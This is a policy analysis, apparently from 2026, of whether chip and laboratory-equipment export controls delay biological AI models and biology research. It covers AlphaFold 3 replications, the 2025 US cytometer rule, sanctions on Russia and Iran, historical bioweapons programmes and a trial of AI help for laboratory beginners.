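| May 2024 | AlphaFold 3 paper and web server | Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | 0 |
| August 2024 | HelixFold3 | Baidu, China | 3 |
| November 2024 | AlphaFold 3 code, with weights for academics | Google DeepMind | 6 |
| November 2024 | Boltz-1 | MIT, United States | 6 |
| January 2025 | Protenix | ByteDance, China | 8 |
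| February 2026 | Protenix-v1 | ByteDance, China | 21 |

Google released the code and weights for AlphaFold 3 on 11 November 2024, according to its *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024). Academics had to request the weights, and the terms prohibited using them or the model's outputs to train similar models, according to Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia*. Before that release, Baidu and ByteDance already had models based on the same ideas. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) dates the first release of ByteDance's Protenix to January 2025, so ByteDance may have had a working version some months earlier.

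The best evidence on how closely the copies matched the original comes from Wohlwend and colleagues. They built Boltz-1 from the published description of AlphaFold 3 and compared the two on 541 recently measured structures and 66 more from an international prediction contest. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, probably because it had extra training data for DNA and RNA. On the measures of how well two molecules fit together, the differences between the models were within the margin of error. The researchers were testing their own model, but they published the code, weights and test data, so others can check the result.

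Boltz-1 took much less training than AlphaFold 3. It was trained for 68,000 steps with 128 examples in each, while AlphaFold 3 was trained for nearly 150,000 steps with 256 in each. Wohlwend and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 3 needed about four times as much computing time, and they credit part of the reduction to their own improvements. Earlier open work also contributed, since about 270,000 of Boltz-1's training structures were predictions that another project had already published.

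The copies of AlphaFold 3 took longer to catch up on harder problems, such as predicting how antibodies attach to their targets. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 had a 47.9 percent success rate at this task on FoldBench, a standard set of tests, well ahead of the other models. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* still placed Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, slightly below AlphaFold 3.

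In December 2025, ByteDance reported that its SeedFold model beat AlphaFold 3 on most of FoldBench's protein tasks, and that one version beat it on antibodies. In February 2026, it described Protenix-v1 as the first fully open model to outperform AlphaFold 3 with the same training data cutoff, a similar size and the same computing budget for each prediction. *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* (2026) cites an April report on a second version of Protenix. These are ByteDance's claims about its own models, but Protenix's licence lets anyone run the same tests.

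Other groups took about six months to nearly match the accuracy of DeepMind's model on most tasks, and about 20 months passed before one claimed to have surpassed it. DeepMind withheld its code from everyone, and each group needed time to rebuild and train the model, so neither figure measures a delay caused by chip controls.

Comparing the copiers with each other is more useful. If a shortage of chips had been the main obstacle, the American groups should have finished well before the Chinese ones. But Baidu released its model three months before MIT did, and ByteDance released its model, Protenix, two months after MIT. The comparison is limited because there were only a few groups, their releases were not equally accurate, and Baidu and ByteDance are rich companies with far more chips than most Chinese laboratories. ByteDance also recruits for Protenix in both Seattle and Beijing. Still,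 the order of the releases gives no sign that the controls delayed the two companies.

Running these models also takes modest hardware. Protenix-v1 has 368 million parameters, less than 1% as many as Evo 2. Wohlwend and colleagues ran their tests on Nvidia's A100, a chip from the generation before the H100, and excluded structures too large for its memory.

### Who builds the models and how many are open

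The United States and China together account for most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, with Britain, Canada, Germany and Switzerland far behind. Of the models with developer information, 29 percent came from organisations in more than one country, so a control aimed at one country would also affect joint work elsewhere. Companies and American developers are much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable.

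Most developers make at least part of their work public:

| What developers share | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Code to run the model | 58% |
| Training data | 46% |
| Code to train the model | 28% |
| Trained weights | 23% |

The low figure for weights makes biological models look more closed than they are. Withholding the weights of a frontier general model keeps out nearly everyone, because few organisations can afford to train a replacement. But someone with the training code, the data and a few chips may be able to train their own copy of a small biological model. About a fifth of the models in the survey are adapted from existing ones, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch. The most common starting point is ESM-2, an open protein model that 58 others build on.

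These percentages are approximate. A language model extracted the details of 1,124 of the 1,196 entries from research papers, and a person checked only some of that work. The survey also misses models that drug companies keep private.

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked more closely at the tools that might be misused. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, reports that they found 1,131 tools from 76 countries. They assessed 57 of the most advanced, from 24 countries, for maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated red, for high concern, and 15 amber, which calls for a case-by-case review. More than 60 percent of the red group (at least eight tools) were open source.

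Zakaria concludes that such tools "often evade traditional control points such as hardware export restrictions", because many need only modest compute and open data. The compute figures support this for biological models in general, but it is harder to confirm for the 13 red-rated tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed. Outsiders therefore can't check how many chips the red-rated ones needed.

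Epoch AI found documented safeguards in only 1.4 percent of biological AI models, excluding frontier language models. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 are exceptions, since their developers removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data. Unlike chip limits, this kind of filtering restricts the capability of concern regardless of the user's hardware. But Epoch AI warns that some safeguards are easy to remove, particularly once a model's weights are public.

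### General models as research assistants

A specialised model is built for a narrow task, and its user has to know what to ask and what to do with the output. General models can help with both. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes agents that combine a general model with planning, memory and outside tools, and can carry out complex tasks by themselves. Some of those tools may be biological models. Zakaria argues that such combinations fundamentally change the risk and could make misuse easier.

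Chip limits affect general models more than biological ones. In the worked example, the cluster that could train a model like Evo 2 in 11 weeks would need 7 years to train GPT-5. If export controls delay Chinese general models by a few months, they should also delay research assistants built on those models. A laboratory that can use an American model instead would avoid this delay.

Running many agents also takes chips. If Kimi K3 ran on 64 H100s, the minimum number of accelerators Moonshot recommends, a cluster of 750 H100s could run 11 copies. Each copy can serve several agents at once, so this would be plenty for one laboratory. A company that wanted thousands of agents working around the clock would need many more chips.

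Agents could also increase demand for specialised models by calling them far more often than a person would. Some predictions improve when a model is run repeatedly. For antibodies, Abramson and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 from 1,000 random starting points instead of the usual five, using about 200 times the computing, and kept the prediction with the highest confidence score. ByteDance found that the accuracy of Protenix-v1 on difficult targets rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so a laboratory with a fifth of the chips loses some accuracy but gets most of the benefit.

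Extra computing power is less useful if the laboratory can't test the results. A chip shortage could hold back an organisation with automated equipment, which might be able to test thousands of predictions a week. A group that can test only a few a month would soon have more predictions than it could use, even with modest hardware.

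## What happens to laboratories cut off from equipment and reagents

A government that can't stop biological AI models from spreading might still slow biological work by restricting the equipment that laboratories use to gather data and test the models' predictions. BIS tried this in January 2025, when it began requiring licences to export two kinds of instrument, partly because the data they produce could train AI systems. There appears to be no public study of whether the rule has delayed anyone. The nearest evidence comes from Russia and Iran, where laboratories lost supplies for several reasons at once.

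### The January 2025 rule

The first kind of instrument is the flow cytometer, which sends cells one at a time through laser beams. Researchers attach fluorescent dyes to molecules of interest, and detectors record the light from each cell. With more detectors, researchers can measure more features of each cell. A spectral cytometer records each dye's full range of colours, which makes similar dyes easier to tell apart. A cell sorter also separates the cells based on these measurements.

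The second kind combines liquid chromatography, which separates the molecules in a mixture, with mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by mass and electric charge. The rule covers only instruments specially designed for "top-down" study of proteins. These instruments measure whole proteins, so researchers can see which chemical changes occur together on the same protein. The more common method cuts proteins into pieces before measuring them.

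The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology To Address Dual Use Concerns About Biotechnology* (2025) sets the export-control threshold for cytometers at 26 detectors or channels, and covers spectral cytometers however many they have. These instruments were previously in a broad entry that required licences for only a few destinations, such as North Korea, so an ordinary Chinese university could usually buy one without a licence.

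Exporters now need a licence for every destination outside a group of close US partners, although an exception covers many of those destinations. BIS reviews applications for China under a presumption of denial. The rule also covers the technology for developing or producing the instruments. It excludes cytometers and mass spectrometers that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised as medical devices, and some listed devices that don't need FDA clearance.

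BIS expected the rule to add about 1,170 licences a year when it estimated the paperwork involved, but it does not appear to have published how many applications it has received, approved or refused. Cytek Biosciences, an American manufacturer, placed 630 cytometers with customers worldwide in 2025. One licence can cover several instruments, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but officials evidently expected the rule to affect a substantial trade.

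The rule still appears to be in force. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review of changes up to June 2026, describes the new controls and mentions no later revision. It also reports that BIS was processing licence applications more slowly than before. So even a buyer whose application succeeds may wait longer for an instrument.

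### How much the data could help AI

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that the controlled instruments produce large, detailed datasets, which a country could use to train AI systems for military purposes. Its *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025) says such data can reveal "complex patterns" in how molecules, cells and organisms work. The rule gives human performance enhancement, brain-machine links and new synthetic materials as examples of military uses, then adds "possibly biological weapons". It is therefore mainly a measure against a military rival, and only partly against biological weapons.

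A cytometer with 26 detectors that examines a million cells produces 26 million measurements. But a million cells from one blood sample are much less informative than a million from a thousand samples treated in different ways. Preparing those samples takes reagents, staff and time, which may limit the amount of useful data more than the instrument does.

The rule's effect on AI depends on the type of model. Cytometers measure which molecules cells carry, so their data suit models that predict how cells will respond to a drug or an infection. Evo 2 learned from DNA sequences and AlphaFold 3 from protein structures, which cytometers don't measure. The rule doesn't cover DNA sequencers or the instruments that determine protein structures, so it should have little effect on either type of model.

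Controls on instruments also can't remove data that laboratories have already published. According to Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*, the US Justice Department has separately prohibited, since April 2025, certain transactions that would give China and five other countries bulk biological data about Americans, such as genetic data. The threshold can be as low as 100 people, and the rule applies even if names are removed. But it covers only data about Americans, so a Chinese laboratory with the equipment can still produce similar data from Chinese volunteers.

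### Industry's objections

Industry's main objection is that Chinese laboratories can buy similar instruments elsewhere. The US-China Business Council's *USCBC Comment on Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025) says that one Chinese company already advertises a 64-channel spectral cytometer and another has a 38-channel model. In mass spectrometry, American companies compete with rivals that manufacture in Singapore, Britain and the European Union, and the council says the rule doesn't apply to those rivals.

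The council represents more than 270 American companies that do business in China, so it has an interest in looser controls. Its examples show that Chinese cytometers exceed the rule's threshold in their specifications, but the number of channels is a poor measure of quality. A laboratory also needs an instrument that detects faint signals, gives consistent results from day to day and comes with usable software. If the Chinese models do all this well, the rule mostly costs American companies sales. If they don't, some Chinese laboratories will get worse data or spend longer checking it.

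The council also surveyed its members about export controls in general. It found that 43 percent had felt their effects, and that 48 percent of those, or about a fifth of all members surveyed, had lost sales to Chinese competitors. The survey covered every industry, so it doesn't show how many laboratory instrument sales moved to Chinese companies.

In its annual report for 2025, Cytek Biosciences warns that the rule may seriously reduce its sales, manufacturing and research, but calls the impact "difficult to quantify". Its revenue rose by 1 percent that year to $201.5 million. Revenue from service and reagents rose by 21 percent and made up 34 percent of the total, which implies that its other revenue, mostly from instruments, fell by roughly 7 percent. Lost sales in China could explain the fall, but so could tariffs or tighter research budgets, and the figures are worldwide.

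Cytek also shows how hard it is to separate American and Chinese supply. It makes instruments and reagents in Wuxi, China, and its subsidiaries there and in Shanghai own 63 Chinese patents on technology their own researchers invented. The control on production technology may limit what the parent company can share with the subsidiaries, but it can't remove the knowledge they already have.

Chinese instrument manufacturers would still need parts. Cytek depends on single suppliers for certain lasers and semiconductors, and says that approving a replacement supplier can take 12 to 24 months or longer. A Chinese manufacturer that lost an important foreign component might need a similar time to replace it, even with a finished design. Its customers might then wait a year or two if they had no other suitable instrument to buy.

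### Russia and Iran

Russian laboratories have faced a much broader cut-off since the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States and the European Union restricted exports of many industrial and scientific goods. Many Western companies also stopped selling or servicing products they could still legally supply. Several large Russian banks lost access to SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. Many scientists left the country, and Western institutions ended joint projects.

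Russian scientists have described long waits for imported reagents, higher prices and trouble repairing Western instruments. Their accounts are good evidence of the kinds of problem they face, but not of the size of the delay, because scientists whose orders arrive on time have less reason to talk about them. Prices in Russia also changed because of the exchange rate and the war. A reliable estimate would need purchase records from before and after the invasion, preferably for the same products.

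Chinese suppliers are the obvious alternative for Russian laboratories, and trade between the two countries grew strongly after 2022. But a Chinese laboratory under similar restrictions would have no larger, friendly economy with its own instrument industry to turn to, and would have to rely mainly on domestic manufacturers. Russia's experience may therefore understate the effect of a complete cut-off on China, although China's industry is much stronger than Russia's.

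Publication counts are a misleading measure of the damage to Russian laboratories. In March 2022 the Russian government suspended its requirement for researchers to publish in journals covered by the main international databases. Large Western publishers stopped selling subscriptions to Russian institutions, and one of the database companies withdrew from the country. The number of Russian papers in those databases could therefore have fallen even if laboratories were doing as many experiments as before. Papers also appear a year or more after the experiments, so early counts mostly reflect work done with older supplies.

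Iran has been under sanctions for much longer. US sanctions formally exempt most medicines and many medical supplies, but banks and manufacturers have often refused lawful sales because they feared penalties or found the paperwork too costly. An Iranian researcher may therefore be unable to buy a harmless reagent that needs no special permission. Surveys can show how common such problems are, but respondents can only guess how quickly their orders would have arrived without sanctions.

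Iran's output of scientific papers grew rapidly in the 2000s and 2010s, even in years when sanctions tightened. That growth is strong evidence that sanctions do not stop research altogether, but weak evidence that they cause no delay, because Iran was also training many more graduate students and its universities rewarded publication. Researchers may also have moved to subjects that need little imported equipment, which would keep the number of papers high even if experimental biology suffered.

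Researchers would need to separate five causes of these problems, which leave different traces:

| Cause | What would suggest it |
|---|---|
| Legal control | Controlled products become scarce while similar uncontrolled ones remain available |
| Supplier withdrawal | One company's products disappear, including uncontrolled ones, while its competitors keep selling |
| Payment barriers | Foreign orders fail whatever the product, while domestic ones go through |
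| Emigration | Output falls even in laboratories that still have working equipment |
| Lost collaboration | Joint papers fall while purely domestic ones hold steady |

Changing a control list directly addresses only the first of these causes. If banks are the main obstacle, a new exemption for medical equipment may achieve little. If emigration causes much of the delay, a government that copies only the export controls should expect a smaller effect.

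### When suppliers do more or less than the law requires

A recent Chinese case shows that suppliers can react strongly to a government list even when it doesn't forbid them to sell. In June 2026 the US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, added WuXi AppTec, which does contract research and manufacturing largely for drug companies, to its list of Chinese military companies. The listing restricted the department's own contracts and exposed the company to further limits under the BIOSECURE Act, which bars federal agencies from buying from certain biotechnology companies.

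According to National Law Review's *BIOSECURE Act Update*, customers and suppliers cancelled contracts within weeks, and some moved their work to competitors. A federal court suspended the listing on 7 August after finding that the department's evidence didn't support it. For example, the department had misread 5.32 percent as a state-linked fund's stake in the company, when the stake was about 0.001 percent.

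The account of cancelled contracts comes from a lawsuit in which WuXi AppTec had to show harm, so the company had reason to emphasise its losses. But the court accepted the evidence, and the speed of the reaction is hard to explain without the listing. A study that counted only legal bans would have missed this effect.

Laboratories under export restrictions can still obtain equipment. BIS put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes on the Entity List in December 2021. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* reports BIS's allegation that the Texas company Plexon then exported eight systems for recording brain activity, worth about $180,000, to the academy without a licence between February 2022 and August 2023. Even lightly controlled goods needed a licence because the buyer was on the Entity List.

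In August 2026 Plexon agreed to a penalty of $1.7 million, more than nine times the value of the goods. BIS suspended the penalty and will waive it if the company passes an outside audit and commits no further violations for five years. The settlement may make other instrument companies more careful. But the academy had the systems three years before the settlement, so the restriction caused little or no delay in this case.

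### Instruments and consumables

A cut-off affects a laboratory's instruments and its consumables at different speeds. Instruments can last for many years, but laboratories use up consumables such as reagents and have to replace them.

Laboratories cut off from new instruments still have their old ones. Cytek had 3,664 instruments in use worldwide at the end of 2025, about 17 percent of them placed that year. If the share was the same in China, a ban on all new sales from the start of 2025 would have left Chinese laboratories at the end of the year with about five-sixths of the Cytek instruments they would otherwise have had. The ban's effect would grow as old instruments failed and researchers elsewhere bought better ones.

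How quickly instruments fail depends on servicing. Suppose that each year 20 percent of the working instruments develop a fault that only the manufacturer can repair. If the manufacturer stops servicing them, a group of laboratories with 100 working instruments will have 80 after one year, 51 after three and 33 after five. A study after the first year would find little damage, even though two-thirds of the instruments will stop working by the end of the fifth year. Engineers can slow this loss by using broken instruments for parts or learning to do repairs themselves.

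The US-China Business Council asked BIS to confirm that the 2025 rule's technology controls don't cover repairs and upgrades after a sale. The rule's text covers technology for the "development" or "production" of the instruments, which suggests that ordinary repairs fall outside it. But a cautious company may stop servicing instruments until a lawyer or official gives it a clear answer. Uncertainty about the rule could therefore harm existing laboratories more than the licence requirement itself.

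A shortage of consumables has an immediate effect but is usually easier to fix. A laboratory with three months of stock that needs six months to find and test a replacement loses three months of work. After that, the main drawback may be a higher price or lower quality. Some consumables are harder to replace because they work only with one maker's instruments, so a laboratory cut off from that maker also loses its supply.

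Instrument makers earn continuing income from both kinds of purchase. Cytek's 2025 revenue from service and reagents was almost $19,000 per instrument in use. This average includes customers who buy little and may include reagents for other companies' instruments, but it gives an idea of how much support a working cytometer needs after the sale.

The effect on research also depends on whether scientists can plan ahead. Suppose a reagent used to arrive in two weeks and now takes ten. A laboratory that can order everything for a project at the start loses eight weeks, but one that needs five rounds of experiments and can't choose the next reagent until it sees the last result loses 40 weeks. AI-guided design often works in such rounds, with each set of results helping to choose the next molecules, so slow deliveries could delay it more than they would delay a single large experiment.

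Switching to a substitute instrument also complicates AI training. Two cytometers can give slightly different measurements of the same cells, so researchers have to calibrate one against the other before they combine the data. A laboratory that changes supplier halfway through a project may spend weeks on this or end up with two smaller datasets. A new laboratory that uses Chinese instruments from the beginning avoids most of this problem.

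### Common lists and their limits

The January 2025 rule was an American decision, but controls on equipment and materials that could help a biological or chemical weapons programme usually start with the Australia Group, an informal arrangement founded in 1985 that includes more than 40 governments. Its members agree on common lists of chemicals, biological agents and dual-use equipment. The lists aren't legally binding, so each government requires licences under its own law. Listed items aren't banned, and most legitimate buyers should be able to get a licence.

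Common lists make it less likely that a buyer refused in one member country will get the same product in another. Members also tell each other about refusals and agree to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. The 2025 cytometer rule lacks this protection, as the council's complaint about European and British competitors shows.

Some of the group's weaknesses are common to any control list. Officials have to describe an item precisely enough for a customs officer to recognise it, so manufacturers and buyers can find products just outside the description. Members also take time to agree on changes and put them into law, and new laboratory methods can become common in the meantime. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) rule, effective 23 December 2024, added and revised controls following decisions at recent meetings.

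China and Russia are not members of the group. They have their own export controls, but the group can't count on them to follow its decisions. Adding more products to the control list would not solve this problem. It could also force officials to examine more licence applications from people who pose no risk, because much of the equipment that might help a weapons programme is standard in hospitals, universities and food companies.

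The Plexon case shows that controlling exports by user and purpose, as well as by item, can cover an instrument that nobody thought to list, but only if the supplier knows who will use it and follows the rule.

### Costs to public health

The equipment in the 2025 rule has mostly civilian uses, including cancer research and drug development. The exclusion for medical devices protects some hospitals but doesn't cover all medical work, because many cytometers are sold for research use only and don't go through FDA authorisation. A Chinese hospital that wants such an instrument for a cancer study may face the same presumption of denial as an engineering institute.

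The council proposed a licence exception for hospitals, drug developers and medical researchers. This would reduce the harm to patients, but a hospital can belong to the military or share its instruments with a university. Case-by-case review would be safer than a general exception if BIS had the staff to decide quickly. Otherwise, a laboratory might wait months for approval.

Delays can also affect people outside the restricted country, because infections cross borders and laboratories that can't maintain their equipment may take longer to identify an outbreak or test a vaccine. Nobody appears to have estimated this harm for the January 2025 rule. It is probably small while Chinese laboratories keep their existing instruments and can buy domestic ones, and it would be larger in a poorer country that depended entirely on imports.

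Export controls could also provoke retaliation. According to Mondaq's account of biotechnology policy, China controls the raw or starting materials for 94 percent of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 70 percent of acetaminophen (paracetamol). If China responded to restrictions on laboratory equipment by limiting exports of these materials, American patients could suffer sooner than Chinese researchers. This risk is hypothetical, but any assessment of the controls should weigh it against the delay to Chinese research.

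### Using equipment in someone else's laboratory

A researcher can use an instrument without owning it, much as an AI developer can rent chips. Contract laboratories run experiments for customers. In some automated laboratories, customers send instructions over the internet and machines do much of the work. Either way, the customer gets data without the instrument being exported.

The January 2025 rule requires licences for the instruments and the technology to make them. It has no provision on the sale of measurements and no equivalent of BIS's remote-access rule for chips. Other laws may still apply to the customer, the samples, the purpose of the work or the data.

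Renting a laboratory is also harder than renting a chip. Computing work moves over a network in seconds, but biological samples usually have to be shipped, and some degrade on the way. The provider's staff handle the samples and can ask what they are for. The authorities may therefore learn more about work done in a laboratory that checks its customers and keeps records than about work done on an instrument shipped abroad. Full automation could weaken this advantage if staff looked at fewer orders.

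Domestic contract laboratories may matter more for China than foreign ones. A cytometer that runs for 20 hours a week in one university could do three times as much work in a shared laboratory that runs it for 60. Sharing may therefore help a country that can't import new equipment get more from what it has, until the shared laboratories are full or the instruments wear out.

China has a large contract research and manufacturing industry. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) says American drug companies depend on it too much to leave quickly. The US government is due to publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" under the BIOSECURE Act by 18 December 2026. The law limits federal business with the listed companies and with companies that use them. This could reduce Chinese laboratories' revenue, but it could also free up capacity for Chinese customers.

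China is making a similar distinction between owning a technology and using it. In October 2026 its government proposed export bans on certain reusable platforms for gene and cell therapies. According to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), a Chinese contract laboratory could still use such a platform to serve foreign customers, as long as ownership stayed in China. The customers would get the results but couldn't produce them independently. An American rule could make the same distinction, but a customer who mainly wants data to train an AI model would still get that data.

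### A study that could measure the delay

The 2025 rule offers a better chance to measure a delay than the sanctions on Russia or Iran, because it covers some instruments and leaves out similar ones. Researchers could compare Chinese experiments that need a restricted cytometer with experiments that can use a conventional cytometer just below the threshold of 26 detectors. Economists made a similar comparison between restricted and dropped product codes after 2007, but they measured patents instead of laboratory work.

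The main outcome should be turnaround time. Laboratories would need to report it from order forms and instrument logs, because people remember delays poorly. Researchers should also measure how many samples each laboratory processes and how much usable data it produces. Publications could provide a later check, because their methods sections usually name the instrument used.

A simple comparison inside China could still mislead. Work with the most advanced cytometers may slow down everywhere because the experiments are becoming more complex. Researchers could allow for this by making the same comparison in a country such as Japan, where American exporters don't need a licence for these instruments. The table uses invented turnaround times, in weeks:

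| Experiments | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, restricted instruments | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| China, just-excluded instruments | 8 | 10 | +2 |
| Japan, restricted instruments | 9 | 11 | +2 |
| Japan, just-excluded instruments | 7 | 8 | +1 |

effect of the rule = (6 − 2) − (2 − 1) = 3 weeks

The Chinese experiments on restricted instruments took six weeks longer, but half of that increase would probably have happened anyway. This estimate assumes that, without the rule, the gap between the two kinds of experiment would have changed by the same amount in both countries. Several years of records from before 2025 would help test that assumption.

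Most laboratories that already own a restricted cytometer will feel little effect at first, so the study should concentrate on those that had money to buy one in early 2025 or whose old instrument was near the end of its life. It could compare laboratories whose instruments shipped just in time to avoid the new licence requirement with those whose orders were a few weeks behind. BIS let shipments already on their way on 16 January go ahead without a new licence if they were exported before 18 February. The timing would be close to chance for many of these laboratories, but there may be too few laboratories for a precise estimate.

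Trade records would be of limited use for comparing shipments before and after the rule. Exporters must now file electronic records for all shipments of these instruments to China and many other countries, so US officials can count them. Before the rule, the same instruments shared a category with many other mass spectrometers and analytical instruments, which makes it hard to produce a comparable count for earlier years. Manufacturers' sales records and Chinese public tenders could fill part of the gap.

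Researchers would also have to record what the affected laboratories bought instead. If the laboratories switched to Chinese cytometers and their turnaround times and data quality stayed the same, the rule cost American companies sales without delaying the work. If turnaround times rose for a year and then recovered, the rule caused a temporary delay while substitutes improved. To connect either result to AI, the study would need to identify which models used the laboratories' data and test whether those models arrived later or performed worse.

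## Whether equipment or skill limits biological work

Export controls on laboratory equipment can delay only work that is short of equipment, so they may not delay a project whose main shortage is skilled people. Evidence on which shortage matters more comes from the histories of weapons programmes and from trials in which beginners did laboratory work with and without AI. A refused purchase hampered Iraq's state programme, but a lack of equipment doesn't seem to have been the main problem for the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In the largest trial, AI models from 2025 did little to make up for beginners' lack of skill.

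### Iraq's failed purchase

According to UNMOVIC, the United Nations commission that inspected Iraq's weapons sites before the 2003 war, no international trade controls covered dual-use chemical and biological goods in the 1970s and early 1980s. Iraq's weapons establishments could buy directly from foreign suppliers.

Most of Iraq's biological weapons work fell outside this period. *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a UN summary, says Iraq did general research in the 1970s but built up the programme only after it had developed and deployed chemical weapons. The biological programme was much smaller than the chemical one and was the most secret of Iraq's weapons projects.

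By the late 1980s, the members of the Australia Group had begun to coordinate their export controls. Iraq later acknowledged that these and other national controls had significantly affected its weapons programmes during that period. The chemical programme ran short of supplies and equipment, and the biological programme failed to import production equipment for a dedicated plant.

After the purchase failed, Iraq continued the programme with equipment from its own civilian sites, and it had biological weapons by the Gulf War of 1991. The programme was probably smaller or slower than it would have been with the imports, but there is no reliable estimate of the difference. Iraq's testimony may also be unreliable, because the government had reason to make its programmes look weak. In 1999, UN inspectors were still waiting for information from several governments to check Iraq's account of its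 foreign purchases.

The chemical programme grew large before the controls existed, while the biological programme stayed small under them. The controls may explain the difference, but so may the biological programme's later start or its greater secrecy.

Import controls on Iraq seem to have worked better after the war, when inspectors could visit Iraqi sites. UNMOVIC (2006) says that import monitoring gave "a high degree of confidence" that dual-use goods did not go to banned programmes. UNMOVIC was judging its own system, but later investigations also found no revived biological weapons programme. A country that restricts exports normally has far less access to the buyer's laboratories than these inspectors had.

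### Why money was not enough for Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo carried out the chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. It had also tried to use biological weapons, without success.

The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that the cult had amassed more than $1 billion in assets and made suspicious chemical purchases through dummy companies. Its New York office, which opened in 1987, looked for high-tech equipment and software, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Cult a Threat to U.S., Panel Told*. A US Senate staff report, *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), examined the cult's activities in seven countries.

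Export controls could do little about much of this buying, because Aum was based in an advanced industrial country and could buy a great deal there. Japanese police might have stopped it sooner, but they did not prosecute despite years of complaints from neighbours and former members.

In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to offer a different explanation for such failures. The book argues that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop because living organisms behave unpredictably, so success depends heavily on specialised knowledge. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and find it hard to write down.

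In an article with the same title, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that teams need good management and a way to share what they learn. Secrecy makes it harder to pass on skills because people cannot talk freely. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley finds these constraints in Aum as well as in state programmes. The same reasoning suggests that secrecy also slowed Iraq, in which case export controls would explain less of the delay.

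Iraq had a state's scientists and industry but ran short of equipment. Aum had money and suppliers but failed anyway. We would expect this if equipment mainly limits organisations that already have the necessary skill. However, Iraq and Aum differed in too many ways for the comparison to establish how much equipment matters.

### The programmes nobody can study

Historians can study only programmes that left records, which may make equipment look less important than it was. Suppose ten governments consider a weapons programme. Six give up early because they can't buy the equipment they need, and the other four find a way around the shortage but later struggle with poor management. A historian who studied those four would conclude that management was the main obstacle, although a lack of equipment had stopped more programmes.

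The bias could also run the other way. A small group that fails for lack of skill may leave even fewer traces than a government that asks a foreign company for a quotation, because the company and its licensing office keep files.

Even the largest biological weapons programmes were obscure for years. The Arms Control Association notes in a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book that much of what is known about the American and Soviet programmes emerged after 1991. No Soviet biological weapons scientist defected until 1989. The histories are good evidence that problems with skill and organisation can hold back a well-funded programme, but they can't show how many programmes export controls prevented.

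### How hard laboratory skill is to learn

Most of these programmes also predate the internet. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology had already made tacit knowledge less of a barrier, for example by letting people watch techniques they once had to learn in person. AI might reduce the barrier further.

Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, doubts that AI can replace much of this skill, since people learn delicate laboratory work from a mentor and partly through muscle memory. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that this treats very different skills as one. They estimate that beginners can learn basic manual techniques within weeks. Diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience, but they argue that a dangerous outcome does not always require such expertise.

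People disagree partly because they have different kinds of work in mind. Many students learn basic techniques quickly, but usually from a teacher who corrects their mistakes. A trial can measure how far beginners get without a teacher.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled parts of a procedure from virus research. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques.

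The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 percent).

Nearly everyone had expected more than the trial found. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to forecast the result. The table gives the median forecasts and the rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

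| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

### What the null result excludes

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the comparison between the groups is very imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of their success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances of success by about three-quarters or more than doubling them.

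Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12.4 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17.5 percent.

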